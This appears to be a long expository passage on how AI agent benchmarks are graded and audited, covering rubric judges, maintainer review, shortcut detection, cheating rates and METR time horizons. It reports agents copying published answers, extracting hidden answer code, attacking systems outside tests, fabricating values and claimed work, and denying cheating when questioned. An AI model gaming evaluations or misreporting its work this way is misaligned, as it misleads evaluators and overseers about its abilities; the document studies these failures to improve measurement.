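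### Do rubrics bring back a fixed route?

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested newer models on open research in a way that needs less expert time. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these into instructions and rubrics, which the scientists corrected. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and GPT-6 Astra judged them.

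None of the 135 papers met every condition. GPT-6 Astra came closest, meeting 84% of the scientific criteria, compared with 80% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow evaluations. These scores suggest real progress, but GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers as well as the other models'. The scientists checked its grading only on papers by three other models, so their check can't rule out that it favored its own work.

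Whether an agent is restricted to one method depends on how the rubric is worded. One draft criterion required a particular software setting, `bzeroflag=1`, in a model of the forces between atoms. This would have worked like a hidden test that accepts only one function name. The scientist replaced the setting with the physical property it ensures, that an isolated atom has zero energy. The revised criterion allows any method that gets the physics right.

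Other conditions still prescribed a procedure. The judge found that 120 papers broke requirements about method or protocol, and 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan dated before the experiments. Only 83 missed the scientific targets, and the other 52 failed for different reasons. The score of zero therefore partly reflects how many conditions an agent had to meet at once. Some of those conditions are worth enforcing. A dated plan, for example, makes it harder to choose a hypothesis after seeing the results.

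Lee and colleagues also deliberately gave every agent its research direction in the instructions, so that a weak paper would reflect poor execution rather than a poor idea. About half the tasks still required the agent to decide what experiment would settle a question. The shadow evaluations left more decisions to the agent, but the Personas instructions still required it to change the model's weights rather than intervene in the model's activity as it runs.

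The judge was most reliable on what the rubrics covered. It agreed with the scientists on all 41 judgments about whether a paper had pursued its direction successfully. Agreement fell to 80% on major weaknesses and 69% on scientific quality and impact. A scientist complained that one paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method, but the judge had rated the same discussion as substantive because it included the comparisons. No paper met all the conditions, so these results do not show whether the judge would recognise one that did.

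Small disagreements also added up, as expected from the 20-criterion example above. Lee and colleagues had two judges grade 52 papers four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same rating all four times on over 92% of criteria but the same overall grade to only 58% of papers. GPT-6 Astra was less consistent on criteria but gave the same overall grade to 87% of papers, because its rating changes more often occurred on papers that had already failed.

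Grading all 135 papers took about 63 hours of computer time, or under half an hour each, whereas a shadow evaluation takes days of a specialist's time per paper.

### An app in a real store

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for a wider group of tests that includes the shadow evaluations. Open-world evaluations use one or a few long tasks, preferably in real settings, and people may help the agent past obstacles. Evaluators mainly study what the agent did instead of calculating an average score. In one example, an Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run.

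CRUX, a group of 17 researchers, ran its first such evaluation on Apple's App Store. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published. The programming was deliberately easy, but the agent also had to put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and pass its review. Apple published the app.

The agent forgot where the right login details were and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. One of these errors required a person to step in. A grader that checked only whether the app was in the store would have missed both. The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app accounted for only $25. The agent spent most of the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had made a decision.

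Kapoor and colleagues see this mainly as an early warning. They told Apple about it a month before publishing because app stores might soon face thousands of automated submissions.

### What one or two runs can show

The app experiment shows that an agent could publish an app with slight human help, but not how often one would succeed. A run could succeed even if the true success rate were only 5%. The table gives the success rates that remain plausible after different results, counting a rate as plausible if it would produce the result at least 5% of the time.

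| Result | Plausible success rates |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | 5% to 100% |
| No success in 2 runs | 0% to 78% |
| No success in 15 runs | 0% to 18% |
| No success in 59 runs | 0% to 5% |

Two rejected papers therefore can't show that agents never, or even rarely, produce publishable research. The figures are also calculated as if the runs were independent and equally difficult, but evaluators choose their tasks and often adjust the harness after trial runs.

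A small study can provide more information than its pass count. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are further from success than two narrow rejections would be. The same weaknesses appeared with a second model and harness, so bad luck is a less likely explanation. Lee and colleagues later found a similar tendency not to start again in 34 of the 64 run records they examined.

A single success is convincing evidence of what an agent can do alone only if the evaluator reports how much help the agent received. Readers also need to know how many other attempts failed, as they do with the AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

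### Is blind peer review a better standard?

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) proposes judging AI work in the ways people already judge each other's, such as through best-paper awards and law reviews. A software maintainer's decision to accept a code change is another example. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions, and the grading went smoothly. The judges had decades of practice and a fairly clear idea of what makes a proof complete.

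Conference reviewers have no such agreed standard. NeurIPS tested its review process in 2014 and 2021 by giving some papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. An acceptance is therefore weak evidence of a paper's quality, and even weaker evidence of the ability of the system that wrote it.

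Acceptance of a paper is weaker evidence of a system's ability when its developer submits many papers. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of at least one success. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers, submitted three of its papers to a 2025 workshop and reported every result. One scored above the acceptance threshold. Other developers don't have to report their rejections.

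Blind reviewers also usually have only a few hours, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line. Lee and colleagues found that 90 of the 135 AI-written papers in their study didn't match their own code and that 68 claimed work the agent had never completed. A reviewer who reads only the paper has little chance of noticing either problem. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues checked the code and records and found no significant deception in the final papers.

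Blind review protects against prejudice towards AI and against graders who prefer their own method. But these advantages don't make up for the hurried reading, the inconsistent decisions and the unreported failures when the aim is to judge whether an agent can do research. An evaluator could keep the blinding and avoid most of these problems by paying several specialists to grade human and AI papers together, with the code available, and publishing every grade. Graders might still recognize the author from the writing, as GDPval's graders did with Grok.

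## Checking whether a pass was earned

Specialists who can see the code behind a submission can also audit the passes that an automatic grader has awarded. They take a sample of passing runs and judge whether the work in each is good and whether the target capability produced it. In the login task, an agent can submit a good repair without any knowledge of security by copying it from the backup folder. An agent can also take no shortcut and write a bad repair, such as one that still accepts a single space as a password. Reviewers who know the field can judge the quality of the work from the submission, but they also need the run record to judge where it came from, because a copied repair and an original one can be identical.

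### Would the project accept the change?

METR has compared test results with human review twice. For its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, such as writing a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and found that none could be merged (added to the project's main code) without substantial extra work.

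Comparing 38% with zero makes the tests look worse than the evidence supports, because only 4 of the 15 changes had passed them. If half of the agent's passing changes were good enough to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time.

All four of those changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked adequate documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one got its main function wrong. One of the four hidden-test passes was therefore false if the target capability is making the function work, but all four were false if it is producing a change that a project can merge. An auditor has to decide which standard to apply before reading any work.

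METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the passing changes mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers spent on these tasks. The estimate is rough and came from people who hadn't written the code. Both projects have high standards, and a less demanding project might have accepted some of the changes unchanged.

In March 2026 METR published a larger study with more realistic reviewers. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified judged 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier study.

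Reviewers can reject good work, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline. For example, if an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers would accept its changes on 25%, its adjusted acceptance rate is 25/68, or 37%. The gap between its test pass rate and its acceptance rate then shrinks from 35 points to 23. METR's actual average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not be accepted.

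The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI work as often as good human work. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 changes, so it also has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's published error figures leave out. In the example above, a baseline of 55% would give an adjusted gap of 15 points, and a baseline of 81% would give 29 points. The existence of a gap is therefore much more certain than its size.

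Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work because many of the additional changes that passed had poor code quality.

There is only weak evidence that test scores generally rise faster than usefulness. Across the five models, the test pass rate grew 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which wasn't the leading model at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year and could easily have been chance. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the gap didn't widen.

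METR also cautions that the agents submitted their work only once, while human developers usually get comments and revise. Better instructions or a round of feedback might have removed many of the faults. The study measures how often a first submission is ready to use, and METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't meet the maintainers' standard.

### Good work from the wrong source

In several runs of the August 2025 study, the agent found the human developer's solution on GitHub, which hosts the projects' code. METR excluded these runs. A reviewer who saw only the submitted code might rightly have approved it, because it worked.

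Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, published in July, describe a way to find such cases called HackDetect. It looks for a chain of three links:

- **Exposure.** The benchmark makes something available that can raise the score without the target capability, such as a published solution or a readable file of answers.
- **Use.** The agent takes advantage of it.
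- **Misleading credit.** The grader rewards the result, so the score overstates the target capability.

One task in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, is to find the shortest fixed sequence of comparisons that will sort any 16 numbers. The agent submitted a publicly documented 60-comparison solution and got full marks. Its run record contains no sign of an independent search, so all three links are present. In another AutoLab task, the agent earned its pass because it wrote a genuine program and ignored the expected results, which were stored where it could read them.

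An agent can also receive credit it didn't earn without taking a shortcut. In WildClawBench, another agent benchmark, an agent had to summarise a book chapter. It read the chapter and stopped without writing a summary, but the grader gave the empty submission full marks.

Whether something counts as a shortcut depends on which capability the benchmark is meant to measure, and an agent can take one without breaking any rule. An engineer who needs a sorting method should look up the best one known, but the same lookup makes the AutoLab score misleading because the task is supposed to measure the ability to search for a solution.

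HackDetect first picks out passages of the run record that might involve a shortcut. A model judge, GPT-5.5, compares each passage with the task's rules, the submission and the score, and must cite evidence for every link. The software then checks that the cited evidence exists. Shao and colleagues tested the judge on 53 runs that people had also labelled. It flagged 31 runs, and in 29 of them the agent had copied its answer from a source. People had found 38 such runs, so the judge missed nine. At least on that benchmark, its counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

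### How often shortcuts produced the score

Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 run records from 15 benchmarks. The rates for individual benchmarks ranged from 0% to 67%, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Benchmark | Flagged | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 331 of 494 (67.0%) | Passing runs |
| AutoLab | 24 of 36 (66.7%) | Tasks with an exposure, whether or not the agent used it |
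| SWE-bench Verified | 23 of 106 (21.7%) | Runs that already looked suspicious |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14 of 130 (10.8%) | Runs that already looked suspicious |
| DeepSWE | 5 of 111 (4.5%) | Runs without such preselection |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 0 of 139 (0%) | Runs without such preselection |

Frontier Science is OpenAI's set of scientific research tasks. The judge flagged 65.0% of GPT-5.5's passes and 69.7% of Kimi K2.6's. In most of the flagged runs, the agent found the paper behind the task and copied its solution. The similar rates for two models from different companies suggest that the cause lies mainly in the benchmark. Together the models passed 494 of 960 runs, or 51%. If every flagged run would have failed without the shortcut, the pass rate would have been 163 of 960, or 17%. Some would probably have passed anyway, but the judge also missed some copied answers, so 17% is only a rough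 estimate.

AutoLab's percentage is almost the same but much less alarming, because it counts tasks where a shortcut was available, and agents solved several of them without using it. The SWE-bench rates come from runs that already looked suspicious, so they don't apply to the whole benchmarks. Five sets of runs had no flagged cases, but four of them came from internal test suites that outsiders can't easily check.

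To measure how much a shortcut raises a score, Shao and colleagues use a simple difference:

gap = score with the shortcut − score without it

Five cases had a suitable comparison, and the score gaps ranged from 0.447 in Frontier Science to 1.00 for the empty book summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. The agents weren't randomly assigned to find the paper, so other differences between the runs may explain part of that gap.

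A constructed example shows how hard it can be to spot a shortcut. The task is to work out from data which variables cause which, but the benchmark happens to list causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. Its code looks like an ordinary modelling choice to anyone who doesn't know how the benchmark generated its data.

Five cases with clear comparisons are too few to establish the typical size of the gap. The effect on a benchmark's average also depends on the share of runs that use the shortcut. A gap of 0.6 in 5% of runs raises the average by 0.03.

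Shao and colleagues sort shortcuts by where they enter the benchmark and suggest a remedy for each. The counts below cover 352 misleading passes from the audits with complete records.

| Source of the shortcut | Misleading passes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Published answers | 303 | Use tasks that agents can't trace to a public solution |
| Readable answers, tests or settings | 36 | Keep grading material away from the agent's workspace |
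| Predictable patterns in the task data | 7 | Hide or vary the patterns |
| Faults in the grading software | 6 | Reject invalid submissions and reset the software between measurements |
| Feedback that reveals the answer | 0 | Limit what each attempt reveals |

Of the 352 passes, 331 came from Frontier Science, so the table mostly describes that benchmark. Shao and colleagues consider predictable patterns and grading faults harder to detect than copied answers, which may partly explain the low counts for those two. Revealing feedback does occur on other benchmarks. EdgeBench's developers reported an agent that made more than 400 submissions and used the error reports to reconstruct the hidden targets.

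### What reading the logs reveals

A broader search of run records can find problems nobody was looking for. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They then used a language model to search the records from four benchmarks for specified behaviours, including shortcuts, violated instructions and obstacles in the environment.

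On AssistantBench, which sets research tasks on the web, agents came across the benchmark's own answers in eight cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once found the answer and carried on without it, and GPT-4.1 also decided not to use one it had found, so treating every discovery as cheating would have misclassified those runs. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce a paper's results by running its code. Some agents looked for the requested detail in the code without running it, and one entered made-up values after the program kept failing.

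The most serious discovery was a flaw in a harness rather than in an agent's choices. One of the official harnesses for τ-bench gives the agent sample conversations to learn from, and these included actual test tasks. The final scores alone would not have revealed the leak. Kapoor and colleagues noticed it only after spending about $1,000 on runs, and they excluded all the results from that harness.

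The logs also helped explain failures. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Without the obstacle, an agent might still have failed later for another reason. Agents on AssistantBench are told not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed this instruction so strictly that it gave no answer even after finding the right information.

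People checked samples of the language model's findings and confirmed 87% to 100% of them. But those samples covered behaviours such as violating an instruction or verifying a result, so they don't show how accurately the model identifies shortcuts. No one measured how many cases the model missed.

AISI looks for cheating with a model monitor and manual reading. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis attempted to cheat in at least some cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a computer outside the exercise. AISI treats its measured rates of attempted cheating as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. As far as AISI knows, none of these attempts inflated its published results.

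Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that oversight is getting harder, and run records may show less as models solve more problems without visible reasoning.

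### Counting a run that used a shortcut

An evaluator who finds shortcuts still has to decide how to score them. Suppose that in 100 runs, an agent passes 40 times without a shortcut, passes 20 times with one and fails 40 times. Its score is 40% if the shortcut runs count as failures, 60% if they count as successes and 50% (40 of 80) if they are left out.

Each score assumes something different about how the agent would have done without the shortcut. The 40% assumes it would have failed all 20 tasks, and the 60% assumes it would have solved them all. The 50% assumes it would have solved the same share of them as of the other 80, which is doubtful if agents mostly take shortcuts when they are stuck.

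METR (2026) faced this choice in June when it was estimating the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
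| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of METR's tasks |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same runs. The estimate that leaves out cheating attempts has a wide interval because excluding them removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Rerunning the affected tasks with the shortcut removed would provide evidence of whether the model can complete them without cheating, so the estimate wouldn't depend on an assumption about how to count those attempts.

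Each model also needs its own audit. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in 25 test scenarios from the AI security company Gray Swan, models took shortcuts at rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scenarios don't show how many of either model's benchmark passes are unearned, but the difference is large enough that correcting both models' scores by the same amount would be risky.

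### From a sample to a corrected score

Reviewing every run is often impractical, but reviewing a random sample can provide an estimate of the true success rate. Suppose an agent makes one run on each of 100 tasks and the grader passes 60. An auditor randomly picks 20 of the passes and 20 of the fails, checks the work, and finds that five of the sampled passes should have failed and two of the sampled fails should have passed.

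| | Passed by the grader | Failed by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 60 | 40 |
| Sampled runs | 20 | 20 |
| Grading errors in the sample | 5 (25%) | 2 (10%) |
| Estimated errors in all runs | 15 | 4 |
| Estimated good submissions | 45 | 4 |

The corrected success rate is (45 + 4)/100, or 49%. An auditor who sampled only the passes would have gotten 45%, because they would have missed the four good submissions that the grader rejected.

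The false-pass rate in the error formula is 29%, because 15 of an estimated 51 bad submissions passed. The 25% is a share of passes rather than of bad submissions, so it can't be used there.

With a sample of 20, the 95% interval for the share of passes that are false runs from about 9% to 49%, or 5 to 29 of the 60 passes. The corrected rate of 49% has a margin of error of about 12 points when uncertainty about the fails is included, so the original 60% is near the edge of the plausible range. Most of this uncertainty comes from the passes, so reviewing more of them would reduce it most. On a larger benchmark, reducing the margin for false passes to about 10 points would require reviewing around 70 passes.

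METR made a similar check in its March 2026 study, whose main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every change that had failed the tests. Maintainers reviewed the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 issues, and for only one issue they found valid work that the tests had rejected. Correcting for this error rate of about 4% gave similar results, although with so few reviews the real rate could be as high as about 16%.

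The reviewer's strictness can also distort the correction. METR's maintainers turned down 32% of human-written changes that their projects had already merged. An equally strict reviewer would reject about six of 20 sampled passes even if all of them were good, which is more than the five that the audit above found to be bad. An auditor can reduce this problem by counting a pass as false only if the reviewer can point to a definite fault, such as an input that makes the program give the wrong answer. The auditor can also mix known good work into the sample, as METR did, to measure how often the reviewer rejects it.

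The estimate also depends on the auditor having picked the 20 passes at random. If the auditor had picked them because they looked suspicious, 25% would probably be too high for the other 40.

So far, this audit has checked only whether the work is good. Suppose the auditor also reads the run records of the 15 good passes in the sample and finds that three depended on a shortcut. Those three are 15% of the sampled passes, which suggests about 9 of all 60 passes were good work that depended on a shortcut. The agent still produced good work on an estimated 49% of the tasks, but if none of the wrongly failed submissions used a shortcut, it used the target capability to produce that work on only 40%. The agent might have been able to solve some of those nine tasks without the shortcut, and rerunning them with the shortcut removed would show how many.

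## What a score allows one to claim

An audit can correct a benchmark score, but the corrected score still describes one set of tasks, attempted with one harness and one budget. People who quote it usually want to say more, for example that an agent can do an engineer's job, or that it is too weak to be dangerous. Four steps lead from a score to a claim that the evidence supports:

1. **Name the capability.** Write down what the agent is supposed to be able to do, without using the benchmark's name. "It scores 80% on SWE-Bench Pro" might become "it can repair unfamiliar code from detailed instructions".
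2. **Compare two imaginary agents, one with the capability and one without.** Work out what verdict the grader would give each of them. An agent that never reads the airline's rules passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, so those passes can't support a claim about following rules.
3. **Look for missing tasks.** List the work that the capability covers in ordinary life, and find out which parts the designers left out because they couldn't grade them.
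4. **Limit the claim** to the kinds of task, the budget, the amount of human help and the level of reliability that the runs covered.

How well a grader separates the two imaginary agents depends on the grading method.

| Grading method | What a pass or high score supports | What a failure or low score supports | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and end-state checks | The work functions in the cases that the designer checked | The work missed a checked requirement, which the instructions may not have stated | Untested qualities, and how the agent got there |
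| A number to be improved | The agent can improve this metric within this budget | The agent found nothing better with this much time and money | Whether the metric was worth improving, and whether judgment or many trials produced the gain |
| Checkpoints | The agent reached the listed results | The agent missed them, perhaps because it took another route | Progress that nobody listed |
| Expert judgment | These specialists consider this piece of work good enough | The work fell short of their standard | Faults that take longer to find than the experts had |
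| Model judge | The work meets the criteria as the judge reads them | The judge considered a criterion unmet, rightly or wrongly | Biases that the judges share, and anything they didn't receive |

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

A single success shows that an agent can do something at least once, if the run record reveals no shortcut or decisive human help. A large budget and many attempts are legitimate for supporting this claim. Kapoor and colleagues argue that warnings about new abilities depend on such best-case results, because an ability that appears only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread.

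Claiming that an agent is reliable requires many runs of the same task. An evaluator would need to see 59 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence. An average over different tasks can't replace these repeats. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could depend on the agent for tasks in the first group, but retrying wouldn't help with those in the second.

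The claim that an agent cannot do something is the hardest to support. The evaluator has to show that the grader would have accepted any valid solution, that no incidental obstacle stopped the agent, and that more time, more money or a better harness wouldn't have helped. Companies still make such claims when they release a model. OpenAI concluded that no GPT-5.6 model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement in its safety framework. METR tested the strongest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, and judged that it didn't meet the framework's highest threshold, "Critical". METR didn't trust its own measurement of task length because the model had cheated, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. These are reasonable evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but indirect evidence of what it could do.

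To claim that agents are improving at a given rate, an evaluator needs results from several models on the same tasks, with the same grader and comparable budgets. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that such claims also need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature, and argues that no measure of AI capability has one. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 85% to 95% are both ten points, but the first removes a fifth of the failures and the second removes two thirds. The choice of scale can greatly change the apparent rate of improvement even within a single benchmark. TasteVal's compute multiplier, for example, has recently grown much faster than its final scores.

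### Why a low score is weak evidence of inability

Suppose an able agent always solves a task if it has enough time, an unable agent always submits bad work, and the grader accepts 15% of bad work. The last column of the table gives the probability that an agent is able after it fails once, if the evaluator initially thought it equally likely to be able or unable.

| Conditions | Able agent fails | Unable agent fails | Chance that a failing agent is able |
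|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time, grader rejects 10% of good work | 10% | 85% | 11% |
| Enough time, grader rejects 40% of good work | 40% | 85% | 32% |
| Enough time in only half the runs, grader rejects 10% | 48% | 85% | 36% |
| Enough time in only half the runs, grader rejects 40% | 63% | 85% | 42% |

With a good grader and enough time, one failure is strong evidence. In the last row it hardly changes the evaluator's opinion.

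Repeated runs help only if the errors are random. If a hidden test requires a function name that the instructions never mention, it will reject an agent's good work every time. Fifty failures on that task would all have the same cause, so they would not be strong evidence that the agent lacks the ability.

Budgets also limit what one can conclude from a failure. METR studied this with the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training competition that Zhao and colleagues also used, in which volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% of speed cost people about $2,500 in labour, and two leading contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. At that rate, $500 of work would gain 0.2%, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. A competent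 human would therefore also tend to show "no progress" on a test with a $500 budget.

METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run and calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each, the budget at which an agent and a person would improve a program by the same amount. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. An agent achieves more than a person on budgets below its horizon and less on budgets above it, so whether AI can improve a program better than a human depends on the budget. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and newer models than the ones it tested may do better.

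An agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a web agent blocked by a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. A person could solve it for the agent in a single long evaluation, but not in hundreds of benchmark runs. The harness can affect the result just as much. METR used a basic harness when it compared hidden tests with its own review of an agent's code, and warned that the results were not an upper limit on what the agent could do.

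### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to turn pass-or-fail results into a general statement about ability. It is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent completes 50% of the time. It therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them.

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable times it uses estimates. The agent then attempts each task six times. Software and people look for cheating in the run records, and reviewers correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length t of a task:

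chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because at t = h the formula gives 1/2. The number β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Turning the formula around gives the horizon for any success rate p, as METR (2026) sets out in a note on its statistical model:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The time horizon depends heavily on the choice of p. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Saying that the model can do five-hour tasks therefore means that it succeeds at about half of them. The two estimates imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete 21% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, but its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds.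 METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR's estimates rose quickly in 2026, and so did their uncertainty:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
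| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The intervals are wide because the suite has few long tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't, so that the horizon falls between them. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little data to determine the upper end of its interval. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer. METR considers measurements in that range unreliable.

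These three estimates predate a larger revision by METR, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

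### The tasks that nobody could grade

METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that software could check. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the benchmark, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. The first is that the tasks are scored automatically, which constrains the form of a solution and reduces the need for value judgments. The tasks also involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a scarce resource, and seldom punish mistakes.

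The argument that selecting gradable tasks inflates the horizon has two parts, one of which concerns the tasks that are missing. A one-hour job is often a well-defined repair, but a job that lasts weeks is more likely to include deciding what a customer needs or whether a line of research is worth continuing. If hard-to-grade work makes up a larger share of long jobs than of short ones, a suite of gradable tasks will be least representative of long jobs, and a strong model's horizon falls in that range.

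Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when software can check success. Kapoor and colleagues note that a task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to train on. Choosing tasks that can be benchmarked therefore also selects the kind of work on which models have had the most useful training.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an agent does much worse on hard-to-grade tasks, and their share of real work grows with length:

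| Length for a person | Success on gradable tasks | Success on hard-to-grade tasks | Hard-to-grade share of real work | Success on all work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 40% | 20% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 65% | 30% | 40% | 51% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 20% | 60% | 32% |

A benchmark with only gradable tasks would put this agent's horizon at 16 hours, but its horizon on all work would be about four hours. Nothing is wrong with any individual task or grade, so an audit of the passes wouldn't reveal the overestimate.

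Leaving out hard-to-grade work inflates the horizon only if agents are worse at that work. They aren't necessarily worse at it, since a friendly email is hard to grade but easy to write. Long tasks with checkable results can also require judgment. An agent with an ambitious research goal has to set priorities and divide its time even if software grades the outcome. The mathematical proofs of November 2026 show how far a model can get on such a task.

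For professional work, however, most of the evidence suggests that agents do perform worse when success is harder to check. METR's task-length page reports lower success on messier tasks, even within the automatically scored suite. The comparison between hidden tests and manual review also supports this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour roughly predicted how often it would pass the hidden tests, but METR found that none of the changes it reviewed manually were ready to merge.

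Much stronger models still show a gap between benchmark results and real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models did worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, although METR's tasks were also easier.

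In its November update, METR tried to measure models' judgment directly. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

### Does hard-to-grade work improve at the same pace?

A horizon can be too high and still grow at the right rate. In its 2025 comparison of tests and manual review, METR suggested that agents might be improving at qualities such as documentation as fast as at core functions, while remaining worse at them. If so, the inflated horizon would overstate what agents can do now but still show roughly how fast they are improving.

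The lag depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the horizon for gradable work is 16 hours, the horizon for hard-to-grade work is four hours, and both double every four months. Hard-to-grade work is then two doublings, or eight months, behind. A 32-fold gap would mean five doublings, or 20 months. Either delay may matter less than the doubling rate for a forecast of when AI will transform the economy.

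Several of METR's results support this reply. Kwa and colleagues found that agents improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks, even though they succeeded less often on the messier ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential trends there, at different levels. Models have also improved on the new evaluation-design task, where METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year ago and rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

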